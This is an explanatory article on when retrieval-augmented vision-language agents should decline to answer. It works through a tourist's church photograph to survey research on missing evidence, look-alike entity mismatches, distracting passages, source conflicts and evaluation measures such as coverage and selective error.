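# When a multimodal agent should decline to answer: missing evidence and evidence about the wrong entity

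## What the agent does and how its evidence can fail

A multimodal agent is a computer system that answers questions about pictures and can look things up first. It is built around a vision-language model, which is a language model that takes images as well as text. The model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from training alone, is limited for most particular buildings, people, products and species. Designers therefore add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents or images for the question and the model uses them to answer. The search may return nothing useful, or material about something else that looks much the same. The agent can then decline to answer, which the literature calls abstention, or give an answer that its evidence does not support.

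Suppose a tourist photographs a village church and asks, "When was this church built?" The agent searches with the photograph and gets back an encyclopedia article on a different church with a similar tower and white front. The article gives the year 1720, but the church in the photograph dates from 1764.

### From photograph to answer

The tourist's question doesn't name the entity, the particular thing it is about, so the agent must identify it from the photograph before it can recall or look up a date. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured whether models fail more often at identifying the entity or at recalling facts about it. They gave 1,257 questions about pictured entities to four vision-language models that reason at length before answering, without retrieval, and had another language model read every wrong answer and the reasoning behind it. On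 average, 76.3% of the wrong answers came from mistaking the entity for a different one. In one example, a model saw a brick campus with a domed stadium and mistook Syracuse University for the University of Northern Iowa. When the researchers replaced the image with the entity's name, the models correctly answered 84.9% of the questions they had failed this way, so a name alone would have fixed roughly 65% of all the errors. The exact shares deserve some caution because the judge was a language model, but misidentification was much more common than failed recall.

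Retrieval turns the two steps into a loop. In the agent that Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Search*, built, the model picks one of four actions at each turn, and whatever comes back joins the material it has for the next turn. Applied to the church, the actions work like this:

- Image search compares the photograph with an index of Wikipedia images and returns the article that belongs to the closest match.
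- Text search takes a written query, such as the church's name plus "year of construction", and returns the three closest passages.
- Captioning produces a description of what is visible in the photograph, which helps with the wording of the next query.
- Answering ends the loop.

To make training examples, Chen and colleagues sorted failed attempts by cause. If the model had the wrong entity, they sent it to image search; if it had the right entity but lacked the fact, they sent it to text search. If the model has misidentified a church, for example, a better text query will only return more text about the wrong one. *Ground Then Rank* (2026) points out that the standard test sets require the system to find both the right article and the right section within it.

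The look-alike usually comes from image search. In *CRAG-MM* (2025), a benchmark for multimodal retrieval, the image-search tool takes a picture and returns visually similar images with descriptions attached, according to *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (2025). Such a search measures only similarity, so if the tourist's church is absent from the index, it returns the closest other church. Chen and colleagues' results show how often this sort of thing happens. Their agent fetched the right article 65.9% of the time on questions where it ran one image search and then answered, and 55.2% of the time where it followed the image search with a text search, presumably because those questions were harder. In the remaining cases it answered anyway. It had no action for declining, and when it ran out of turns the procedure returned the last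 valid answer, if there was one, which for the tourist would be 1720.

### Four states of evidence

Just before it answers, the agent can be in one of four positions, and a good answer differs from one to the next.

The evidence may be right and complete, meaning that the article is about the photographed church and gives 1764. The agent should then say 1764, preferably naming the church so that the tourist can check the answer. Abstaining would be a mistake, and safeguards cause this mistake often enough that it should be counted.

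Evidence is missing when the search returns nothing, a general page on baroque architecture, or an article on the right church that omits the date. A good reply names the church, if the agent has identified it, and says that the agent could not find the date. Either no available source records the date, or one does and the search missed it. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), a study of 800 questions marked unanswerable in two text datasets, has a category for simple factual questions whose answers were on the web, in articles that retrieval had failed to find. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) estimated in *CRAG*, a text-only benchmark for retrieval-augmented answering, that the top five web pages contained the needed fact for about 69% of questions, and the top fifty for 85%. So five pages lack the fact for about three questions in ten, and reading all fifty would supply it for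 around half of those.

The 1720 article is identity-mismatched evidence because it answers the question for a different church. The mismatch is hard to catch because the article describes a church that fits the photograph and gives a construction date. A system that checks only whether the retrieved text contains an answer will accept it. The agent has to compare the church in the article with the one in the photograph, and 1720 is not an acceptable answer unless the agent can establish that they are the same. A similar problem occurs in text retrieval, and Yang and colleagues deliberately included entities with similar names in their database, such as "phantom" and "phantom of the opera".

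Finally, the evidence may be contradictory or degraded. Two sources on the right church may give different dates, 1764 and 1791, perhaps because one counts a rebuilding after a fire. Or the photograph may be too blurred to tell two candidates apart. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) call a question answerable only if the evidence unambiguously supports at least one answer. Where several answers are equally defensible, they want the model to abstain. They found that models abstain when the evidence is absent but try to reconcile evidence that is contradictory or degraded. Their rule suits a benchmark, which needs one correct response per question, but a tourist may be better off with both dates and the source of each.

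A single search can return both an undated article on the right church and the 1720 article on its look-alike. The look-alike's article is a distractor, an item related to the question that does not support the right answer. This is a case of missing evidence, because the only date in the retrieved text is for the wrong church.

### Unsupported and wrong are different faults

An answer is unsupported when the evidence about the right entity does not establish it. It may still be correct. If the agent holds only the look-alike's article and replies "1764", the year came from parametric knowledge or from luck. The opposite also happens: an article on the right church misprints the year as 1746, the agent repeats it, and the answer is supported and wrong. (Evidence from which a plausible answer follows is called sufficient context, whether or not that answer is true.)

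Chen and colleagues found that their agent answered correctly 70.4% of the time when it had fetched the right article and 11.4% of the time when it had not. They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge whether the fetched evidence supported each correct answer. It judged that the evidence did so for 84.8% of correct answers on one dataset and 85.6% on the other, which leaves about 15% without support. Before the agent was trained to search, more than half of its correct answers lacked support. Luck is probably not the main explanation. The researchers took questions where both the article and the answer had been right, removed the article, and asked the underlying model again. It still answered about a third of them correctly.

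An agent that declines to give answers it cannot support will lose some right ones. With a perfect detector for wrong articles, the agent of Chen and colleagues would lose 11.4 right answers and avoid 88.6 wrong ones in every hundred such cases, or nearly eight errors avoided for each right answer lost. Real detectors are worse than that. But the tourist cannot tell whether an unsupported answer is right, like 1764, or wrong, like 1720, and anyone who evaluates the system on correctness alone will credit it for right answers whether they came from evidence or luck.

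### Four measures and a worked example

Suppose an agent receives 100 questions. The counts below are invented.

| State of the evidence | Right | Wrong | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and complete | 50 | 4 | 6 | 60 |
| Missing | 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| About the wrong entity | 1 | 12 | 2 | 15 |
| Contradictory or degraded | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| All questions | 56 | 24 | 20 | 100 |

Write R for right answers, W for wrong answers and N for all questions, including those the agent declined.

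| Measure | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (R + W) / N | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Selective error | W / (R + W) | 24 / 80 = 30% |
| Hallucination rate | W / N | 24 / 100 = 24% |
| Truthfulness score | (R − W) / N | 32 / 100 = 0.32 |

Coverage is the share of questions that the agent answers. Selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes it as the special case of selective risk in which each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0. Selective risk more generally can give some errors more weight than others. The other two measures follow Yang and colleagues. Their truthfulness score averages 1 for each right answer, 0 for each abstention and minus 1 for each wrong answer. In their study, human graders could also award half a point for a useful answer with minor errors, and a request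 for clarification counted as an abstention.

Hallucination rate equals coverage times selective error (0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24), and truthfulness equals coverage times one minus twice the selective error (0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32). Hallucination rate is easy to confuse with selective error, which makes systems that rarely answer look better than they are. An agent that declines 90 questions and gets 5 of the other 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 5%, although half of its answers are wrong. The name is also misleading, because 1720 copied faithfully from the wrong article counts as a hallucination, while a correct answer of 1764 produced without any evidence does not. None of the four measures shows whether the evidence supported an answer. At least three of the 56 right answers in the table were unsupported, because the agent gave them with missing or mismatched evidence.

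A check that catches every identity mismatch would make the agent decline all 15 questions in that row, removing one correct answer and twelve wrong ones. Coverage would fall to 67%, selective error to 18% and the hallucination rate to 12%, while truthfulness would rise to 0.43. If the check also rejected ten correct answers from the top row by mistake, coverage would drop to 57% and truthfulness to 0.33, almost where it started. Whether the check is worth having would then depend on how much worse a wrong date is than no date.

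Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now long superseded, with and without web pages. With retrieval, the model answered many more questions but gave only slightly more correct answers. Without web pages, it answered 33.5% of questions correctly and 13.5% incorrectly and declined the rest, for a truthfulness score of 20.0 on their percentage scale. With up to five pages, it answered 35.9% correctly and 28.2% incorrectly, and the score fell to 7.7. By the formulas above, coverage rose from 47% to 64% and selective error from 29% to 44%.

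### Where the problem came from

The vocabulary is older than vision-language models, and the systems behind the results below are obsolete. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace the idea of a classifier that can reject a case back to Chow's work in 1957 and 1970. They describe such a classifier as two functions, one that produces a label and one that accepts or rejects the case. Coverage is the average rate of acceptance, and risk is the average loss on accepted cases. They also proved that guaranteeing no errors can, in the worst case, force a linear classifier to reject everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the scheme to image recognition, with a threshold on the network's highest output score. On ImageNet, they could guarantee, with 99.9% probability, that the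 correct label would be missing from the network's five best guesses at most 2% of the time, while the network classified almost 60% of the test images.

Early reading comprehension test sets guaranteed that the paragraph contained the answer, so a system could do well by picking the most likely phrase. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer. The question writers had to make sure that the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. The best system scored 66.3 on a measure of overlap with the reference answers, against 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a program that always abstained. In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, 21 came from swapping an entity, number or date. One asks for the sea-level projection in a fourth assessment report when the paragraph gives the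 figure from the third, which is the text version of the church problem. For both systems and people, about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible wrong answer in the paragraph.

In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) extended abstention to questions about images. Their best models were over 70% accurate when they had to answer every question. When the models used their own probabilities to decide whether to abstain, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions at a 1% error rate. A separately trained component that estimated whether each answer was correct raised that share in one case from 6.8% to 15.6%. In both SQuAD 2.0 and this work, the paragraph or picture came with the question, so the researchers could not measure errors caused by a failed or misdirected search for evidence.

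## Why a model answers from related but wrong evidence

Newer experiments that deliberately show a model misleading material support two explanations for why an agent would tell the tourist 1720. The first is that text on the same topic as the question distracts a model more than unrelated text does. The second is that models are poor at weighing text, pictures and parametric knowledge when these disagree. A third explanation, still a hypothesis, is that a model tends to answer when its evidence looks complete and to decline when something is obviously missing. Most of the experiments on distraction used text alone. Nearly all the models were small or have since been superseded, so the direction of a result is more reliable than its exact size.

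### Related text distracts more than unrelated text

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured distraction as a failure to abstain. They gave a language model a question and one passage that does not answer it, and told the model to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage contained no answer. The distracting effect of a passage p for a question q is the probability that the model does anything else:

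DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A passage scores 0 if the model is certain to decline and 1 if it is certain to answer. The score also rises when the model ignores the instruction and answers from parametric knowledge, so the researchers used it mainly to rank passages for the same question.

Some of the passages came from searches of Wikipedia, after the researchers had removed any that contained or implied the right answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote the rest, in four kinds:

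- A related-topic passage deals with something close to the question. For "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", it gives the birthday of his son Robert.
- A hypothetical passage describes a situation in which the answer would be different, such as a Roman custom in reply to a question about fifth-anniversary gifts.
- A negation mentions a wrong answer in order to deny it.
- A modal statement offers a wrong answer with a warning that it is uncertain.

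The researchers tested seven text-only models from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Of the four written kinds, modal statements distracted the models most on average and related-topic passages least. The top search results were among the most distracting passages, and were more distracting when a second model had re-ranked the results by relevance. An agent with a better search tool would presumably find the right article more often, but get a more convincing wrong one when the search fails. Mostly the same passages distracted the different models, so swapping one model for another may not help much.

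Amiraz and colleagues measured how much distraction lowers accuracy by putting a distracting passage next to one that contained the answer. Passages with a distracting effect above 0.8 lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 percentage points, depending on the model, while passages below 0.2 lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, had the smallest loss from the strong distractors, but its accuracy still fell from 81.1% to 75.2%. One question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". A distracting passage mentioned, as a popular misconception, that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B gave that film as its answer, even though the right passage was in the same prompt.

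The passage about Lincoln's son is the closest of these to the tourist's problem, because it gives the right kind of fact about the wrong entity. It belongs to the least distracting kind, but that finding probably doesn't carry over to the tourist's case. The Lincoln question and the passage contain different names, so a model can spot the mismatch by reading. The tourist asks about "this church", which doesn't conflict with the name in the article, so the model has to get the conflicting name from the photograph.

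Training a model on strong distractors can improve its accuracy without teaching it to abstain when evidence is missing. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and then tested it on questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. On one dataset, its accuracy on those questions rose from 12.8% to 32.0%. The additional correct answers must have come from parametric knowledge or luck, since the retrieved passages didn't support them. A designer who copied this training would get a model that doesn't rely on the 1720 article but still answers with an unsupported date.

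Amiraz and colleagues compared strong distractors with weak ones and relied on earlier work for the claim that random passages do little harm. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared distractors with random text directly. They gave seven reasoning models text-only questions from eleven datasets covering retrieval, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each question was given in four settings: alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, or with a hard negative, which was a text that a language model had written to fit the question without helping to answer it. Averaged over the datasets, the score of Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro fell by 9.0% with random documents and by 38.3% with hard negatives.

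The results on MultihopRAG, a retrieval dataset whose questions need several documents, vary more between models than the averages suggest.

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.0 | 74.0 | 31.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 65.0 | 60.0 | 28.0 |
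| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 75.8 | 66.0 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.0 | 71.0 | 26.0 |

Five of the seven models lost more than half their score when given hard negatives and much less when given random documents. For gpt-oss-120b the two kinds made little difference, and DeepSeek-R1 did far worse with random documents. The effect of hard negatives also depends on the dataset, as on SealQA, another retrieval set, they lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score only from 65.6 to 64.0.

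The paper's headline drop of up to 80% is for the smallest DeepSeek model and depends on the harmonic mean, an average that very low scores dominate. Most of the drop comes from one tool-use dataset, where the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. An ordinary average of the same eleven scores falls by about 45%, which is still a lot.

Lee and colleagues also ran the models as agents, with tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The agents did better than the models alone on clean questions but worse on questions with distractors. The researchers think this is because an agent treats whatever its tools return as reliable and carries early mistakes into later steps, though they did not test this explanation separately. In the church example, an agent that took the look-alike's name from the first article would then search for that name plus "year of construction" and find more pages that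 give 1720 as the date. Those pages would seem to confirm the answer, but both searches rest on the same misidentification.

Changing the prompt only raised Qwen3-4B's average score with hard negatives from 24.6 to 25.0. The score reached 33.4 when the researchers trained the model with a reward for both answering correctly and picking out the useful material as it reasoned.

The hard negatives in that study were synthetic, but *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) used real documents. The researchers took 270 questions about 85 long PDF documents and added two or four other documents to the one with the answer. To find hard negatives, they searched for documents on the same topic and checked that none contained the answer. For the random distractors, they used the hard negatives of other questions, which kept the two groups at a similar length. The documents exist as plain text,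 page images and PDFs, and the models can read images, but the comparison of distractors used text because a source plus its distractors was too large to send as images or PDFs.

| Accuracy (%) | Source alone | 2 on topic | 2 random | 4 on topic | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

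Documents on the same topic lowered the score of gpt-5-mini, an OpenAI model, by 3 to 4 points more than random ones did. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers pooled the results for two and four documents (p = 0.016). For the other two models, the direction of the difference changes between two documents and four, so there is no clear effect. The scoring also counted refusals as wrong, so some of the lost points may come from refusals rather than from answers based on the wrong document.

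Scores fell by a few points here but by more than half in *Lost in the Noise*, probably because the distractors differed. A text that a model writes to fit one question is more distracting than a real report on the same subject, which may contain nothing that looks like an answer. The look-alike's article is a real document, but it contains the kind of date the tourist wants, so it may be more distracting than the documents Luo and colleagues used. Their test, like the accuracy test of Amiraz and colleagues, also left the right document in the prompt, while the tourist's agent has only the wrong one.

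The first cause is well established for text-only input, with exceptions for particular models and datasets. None of these three studies tested whether a picture of a similar building distracts a model more than a picture of an unrelated object, such as a bicycle.

### When text, picture and parametric knowledge disagree

The tourist's agent may have information that doesn't fit together. The photograph shows one church, the article describes another, and the model may retain a weak trace of the year 1764 from training.

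Catapang (2026), in *When Image and Text Disagree*, introduced CMC-Bench to measure how models handle such conflicts. It has 3,768 instances built from two existing test sets, ChartQA, which asks about charts, and MMMU, which uses college-level exam questions with pictures. The conflicts are factual, temporal, about an entity, or about granularity. For each question, the right answer is supported by both the text and the image, only the image, only the text, or neither. The accuracy of four open vision-language models was 17 to 46 percentage points lower when text and image conflicted than when they agreed.

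Catapang found that models often lean towards one kind of source instead of judging which source is right in each case. Those that lean towards text did especially badly when only the image was correct, as it is for the tourist. The models also failed in different ways, with Qwen3-VL-4B declining to answer in 31.7% of conflicts and Gemma-3n-E2B giving an unsupported answer in 51.9%. Both models are small, and reading a chart is a different skill from telling two churches apart, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a larger agent would accept the 1720 article.

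*Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) shows most clearly how strongly text can dominate. Its benchmark, QIMG-7, has 110 questions about people, events, products and similar subjects, each calling for an answer of several sentences. Each question appears with correct text or with text in which a model has changed at least two facts, and with a correct image or one of seven kinds of misleading image. In one kind, an entity swap, the image comes from a different question. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well reliable evidence supported it. The average scores for GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, were as follows.

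| What the answer drew on | Correct text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric knowledge alone | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| Retrieved text | 0.920 | 0.430 |
| Retrieved text and image | 0.908 | 0.490 |
| Field-Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 |

With altered text, the model did much worse than with no evidence. It could evidently state many of the facts unaided, but failed to when the text contradicted them. Altered text also lowered the score for text and image together in the other three models, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Misleading images had very little effect by comparison. With correct text, the seven kinds of misleading image together changed the average score by at most 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. With altered text, swapping the entity in the image gave a score of 0.469, close to the overall 0.490.

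QIMG-7 shows that these models follow retrieved text even when it contradicts something they could have answered correctly without it. The results don't establish that a wrong image is harmless, because a model can ignore the image and still answer the QIMG-7 questions, whereas the tourist's question makes no sense without a picture. The altered texts also contain false statements about the right entity, while the look-alike's article contains true statements about the wrong one.

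Eletter and colleagues propose a remedy called Field-Selector, shown in the last row. The system first writes three answers, one from parametric knowledge, one from the text and one from text and image. A model then rates how reliable the text is and proposes which answer to use. If it rates the text as weak, suspicious or conflicting, the system returns the answer from parametric knowledge. Field-Selector lowers the score by 2.7 points when the text is correct and raises it by 26.1 when it is not. Rating the text without looking at the image gave almost the same overall result. But with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the method lowered the score on altered text from 0.376 to 0.255, presumably because that model cannot judge reliability well.

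The remedy works only if the model can already answer correctly on its own. For a village church it usually can't, and the system has no option to decline, so it might correctly reject the 1720 article and then return a guess.

*CC-VQA* (Hong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the tourist's case. Hong and colleagues tested a system that retrieves encyclopedia articles for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 10,000 questions from InfoSeek, a benchmark about pictured entities. Retrieval raised accuracy by 16.82% over the model's own answers, but it also led the model to answer wrongly on 10.53% of the questions it had answered correctly without retrieval. Hong and colleagues attribute these new errors to conflict between the retrieved information and the knowledge stored in the model's parameters. That is probably part of the cause, but the 10.53% could include both cases where the model misused an article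 about the right entity and cases where it trusted an article about a look-alike.

The proposed fix uses the picture to settle the conflict. The model writes out what it believes from training, then lists the visible features each account depends on. In one example, two accounts of a mushroom describe different stems, and the model checks which stem is in the photograph. The same check would expose the mismatch if the look-alike's article mentions an onion dome and the tourist's photograph shows a plain spire. Together with changes to how the model reads and weights the retrieved sentences, this check raised accuracy by 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

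Retrieval can turn a model's right answer into a wrong one, even when the correct document is in the prompt. Jung and Wang (2026) call this recorruption in *The Cost of Context*. They tested it on chest X-rays, aerial scenes, and photographs of people at work, where the model had to use a pronoun that matched the person.

| Task and model | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
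|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MedGemma-4B | 63.76% | 66.33% | 28.00% | 13.56% |
| People at work, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.91% | 84.34% | 26.62% | 5.41% |
| Aerial scenes, SkySenseGPT-7B | 68.90% | 65.74% | 44.68% | 24.75% |

Jung and Wang describe the added text as accurate, but for the X-rays and aerial scenes, the correct document came with four others that a search had returned as similar. Only the photographs of people came with a single, neutral text about the profession, and retrieval turned the fewest right answers wrong for those photographs. The tasks and models also differ, so this comparison is weak evidence, but related documents may have caused some of the recorruption in the other two rows by distracting the models.

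The table also shows why retrieval can lower accuracy while correcting many mistakes. Let a be the accuracy without retrieval, c the share of wrong answers that retrieval corrects and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy with retrieval is then

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

and retrieval helps only if c/d is greater than a/(1 − a). For the aerial scenes c/d is 1.81 and a/(1 − a) is 2.22, so the model loses. A model that already answers most questions correctly has more to lose and less to gain. Other things being equal, an agent should therefore gain more from retrieval on an obscure village church than on Notre-Dame, where the model probably knows the date and a wrong article can only do damage.

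Jung and Wang also looked inside the models for a mechanism. When a model is about to write the first word of its answer, it spreads a fixed amount of attention over all the pieces of its input, so text and image compete for it. The researchers measured two quantities. One is the total attention on the image, M. The other is how concentrated that attention is within the image:

S = 1 − H / log n

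Here n is the number of image pieces and H is the entropy of the attention across them. S is near 1 when the model attends to one small region and 0 when it attends equally to all the pieces. Both M and S fell when the researchers added text. A longer input is expected to lower M, but the fall in S means that the remaining attention to the image was also less focused.

The researchers found the same fall in attention to the image when the model answered correctly, which is a problem for this explanation of errors. They infer that many correct answers with retrieval are lucky, because the model tends to copy from whichever part of the text it is biased towards. In support, they found that accuracy was highest when the needed evidence was in the last fifth of the text. Alternatively, losing some attention to the image may often do no harm.

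Their intervention is better evidence than the correlation. It restores attention to the image and reduces attention to text at the beginning and end of the input. With it, the share of correct answers that retrieval turned wrong fell from 13.56% to 8.40% on the X-rays, from 5.41% to 4.64% on the people and from 24.75% to 23.63% on the aerial scenes. Attention therefore seems to explain a fair part of the damage on the X-rays and little of it on the aerial scenes. Even with the intervention, accuracy on the aerial scenes was 66.31%, below the 68.90% that the model reached without retrieved text. For the tourist's agent, this may mean only that a long article can draw the model's attention away from the tower that would have shown that the article was about the wrong church.

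Not all studies find that models favour the text they are given. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025), which has 1,573 conflict instances, some of them about people and buildings, reports that models tend to favour parametric knowledge over external evidence. The choice of entities may explain the difference. The benchmark's builders asked a language model for the most prominent examples of each type, such as the footballer Messi, and a model is likely to have firm knowledge of those. If that is right, the same agent could ignore a correct article about a famous cathedral but answer from a wrong one about a village church. None of these studies tested this by varying how well known the entity is while holding the conflict fixed, so it remains a guess.

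There is thus good evidence that models, including vision-language models, handle conflicts between sources badly. Which source they follow depends on the model, the task and probably the entity. It is less clear why they handle conflicts badly. *CrossCheck-Bench*, a set of about 15,000 questions on contradictions between pictures and text, points out that developers train and evaluate these models mainly on matching images and text. A model that has rarely seen a mismatched pair might well have learned to assume that the article next to a photograph is about the thing in it. This is a sensible conjecture, but testing it would require training comparable models with and without mismatched pairs.

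### Whether complete-looking evidence invites an answer

The remaining hypothesis is that a model answers from evidence about the wrong entity because that evidence seems complete. When a search returns nothing or an article gives no date, the gap is visible and the model can report it. But the article about the look-alike describes a church like the one in the photograph and gives a year of construction, so it seems to match every part of the question.

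Systems tested on SQuAD 2.0 often gave the plausible but wrong answer in the paragraph, and GPT-4 Turbo declined less often once it had web pages to read. Amiraz and colleagues found that modal statements, which give a wrong answer in uncertain terms, distracted models more than passages on a related topic did. Models therefore seem prone to use a passage that offers an answer to the question, even when the passage casts doubt on that answer.

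None of this isolates the effect of completeness, because other factors change along with it. A modal statement differs from a related-topic passage in its subject as well as in offering an answer, and retrieved pages add length and topical words along with apparent answers. Developers also often score models in a way that rewards guessing, which would push a model to answer regardless of what its evidence looks like.

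A cleaner experiment would change one thing at a time. In NQ-SWAP, an existing text dataset of 4,746 items, the answer in each passage is replaced with a different entity. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that 97.9% of the original and altered passages are identical once the answers are masked, so little besides the answer changes. For the church, a researcher could prepare three versions of the look-alike's article. The first would include the sentence about construction, with the year 1720. The second would omit that sentence without leaving a noticeable gap. The third would keep the sentence but replace the year with a visible blank.

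If completeness matters, the model should decline least often with the first version and most often with the third. The key comparison is between the second and third versions, because neither contains a date. If the model declines equally often with both, it answered from the first version because there was a date to copy, and completeness isn't needed to explain the error. In that case, a designer might only need to hide candidate answers until the agent has confirmed the entity. If the whole appearance of the article matters, the agent would have to check the entity before reading the article.

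The closest thing to a test so far is MM-AQA, a benchmark on which Madhusudhan and colleagues found that models abstain more readily when evidence is absent than when it is contradictory or degraded. The hypothesis predicts this result, though contradictory evidence also gives the model something to copy, which absent evidence does not. The 1720 article is an intact and accurate account of a church, so if the hypothesis is right, a model should be even less inclined to decline when it has such an article than when it has two sources that disagree.

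## Checking that the evidence is about the right entity

An article about a church that looks like the one in the photo may not have any obvious gaps, so the agent has to check directly whether the article is about the right church. The agent can confuse the two churches when the model recognises the image, when the image search returns candidates, when the agent chooses among them, or when it writes the answer.

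### Where the wrong entity gets in

In tests by Min and colleagues, about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from failing to recognize the entity. They suspected that identification succeeds when the image contains a visual detail distinctive enough to identify the entity, which they call an entity-recall clue. In a painting of two bearded men, for example, a pair of keys points to Saint Peter.

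To test the idea, they chose pictures that a model identified correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, so the model evidently had the knowledge it needed. For each picture, they took one failed attempt and found where the reasoning first named a wrong entity. Just before or just after that point, they inserted a clue, a general description of the image, or nothing, and let the model continue. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with inserting nothing.

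| Inserted text | Before the first wrong name | After the first wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-recall clue | +13.3 | +7.2 |
| General description | +2.1 | −0.7 |

A white front and a tower fit both of the tourist's churches, but an unusual dome or a carved coat of arms might be a clue. In this experiment, however, a model that knew the answer proposed the clues, and the researchers kept only those from which another model could name the entity without seeing the picture. The gain therefore shows how much a good clue helps, but not that an agent will find one. When Min and colleagues trained two small models to look for clues, the average accuracy of the larger one, Qwen3.5-9B, rose from 35.6% to 37.7% across three tests of naming entities.

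Not every failure of this kind is a confusion with a look-alike. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, wanted to study recall separately from recognition, so they first asked each model to name the entity and discarded the question if it couldn't. Pixtral-12B, an older open model, failed on about 24% of the questions. The researchers audited 100 of these failures by hand and found four types:

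- The model named a similar entity, such as the RMS Mauretania for another ship, the SS Monterey.
- It gave an imprecise name, such as Jackson County for City Point, Wisconsin.
- It used different wording for the right entity, such as "6 Foto Art Festival" for "FotoArtFestival".
- It was completely wrong, as when it answered "European Union" for a hotel that was flying the EU flag.

Confusing the two ships is the same problem as the tourist's. Venhoff and colleagues found imprecise names and differences in wording most often and complete misses rarely, though they don't give a count for each type. The festival case is especially relevant to anyone building a check, because a program that compares names letter by letter would reject a correct identification.

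The image search also adds errors. In *MMAgent-R2*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often their search tool ranked the right entity first. It did so for 53.7% of questions on InfoSeek, with a knowledge base of 100,000 Wikipedia pages, and for 15.4% on Encyclopedic-VQA (E-VQA), a similar benchmark with about 2 million pages. The right entity was among the first fifteen results for 80.2% of InfoSeek questions and 37.8% of E-VQA questions. So for most E-VQA questions, an agent that had to pick one of the fifteen would pick a wrong one.

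Even when the right entity is among the candidates, text about them may not help the agent choose. Zhang and colleagues use almost the same question as the tourist's as an example, asking when a wooden church was built. The candidate churches differ in their roof tiers and the arrangement of their domes. The researchers argue that text can't convey such fine differences, but many earlier systems sorted their candidates by text.

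An agent can also settle on the wrong entity when no look-alike is involved. Dai, Lu and colleagues (2026) report such a failure in their own search agent, in *SimpleSearch-VL*. The picture only loosely hinted at songwriting, and the image search returned general pages on that subject. The agent then searched for text, found pages about Taylor Swift's induction into the Songwriters Hall of Fame, and answered with her name instead of the expected answer, Ben Peters. Because the pages were consistent with one another, reading more of them would not have revealed the mistake. Comparing pictures would not have helped much either, since the search had found no picture of Peters.

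### Why citation and faithfulness checks miss the error

A faithfulness check tests whether the retrieved text supports each claim in an answer. A citation check tests whether the cited passage supports the sentence that cites it. If the agent says the church in the photograph dates from 1720 and cites an article about a similar-looking church, the answer passes both checks, because the article gives that year and neither check uses the photograph.

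*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) discusses whether the model used the passage it cites, which these checks also miss. A model that already knows the answer can write it and then attach a passage that fits. Three possible replies to the tourist show how this fault differs from citing the wrong entity.

| Reply | Passage contains the date | Model used the passage | Passage is about the right church |
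|---|---|---|---|
| 1720, read in the look-alike's article | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1764, recalled from training, with the right article cited afterwards | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1764, read in the right article | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three replies pass a check on the date alone. A test of whether the model used its source would reject the harmless reply in the middle row and accept the wrong one in the top row.

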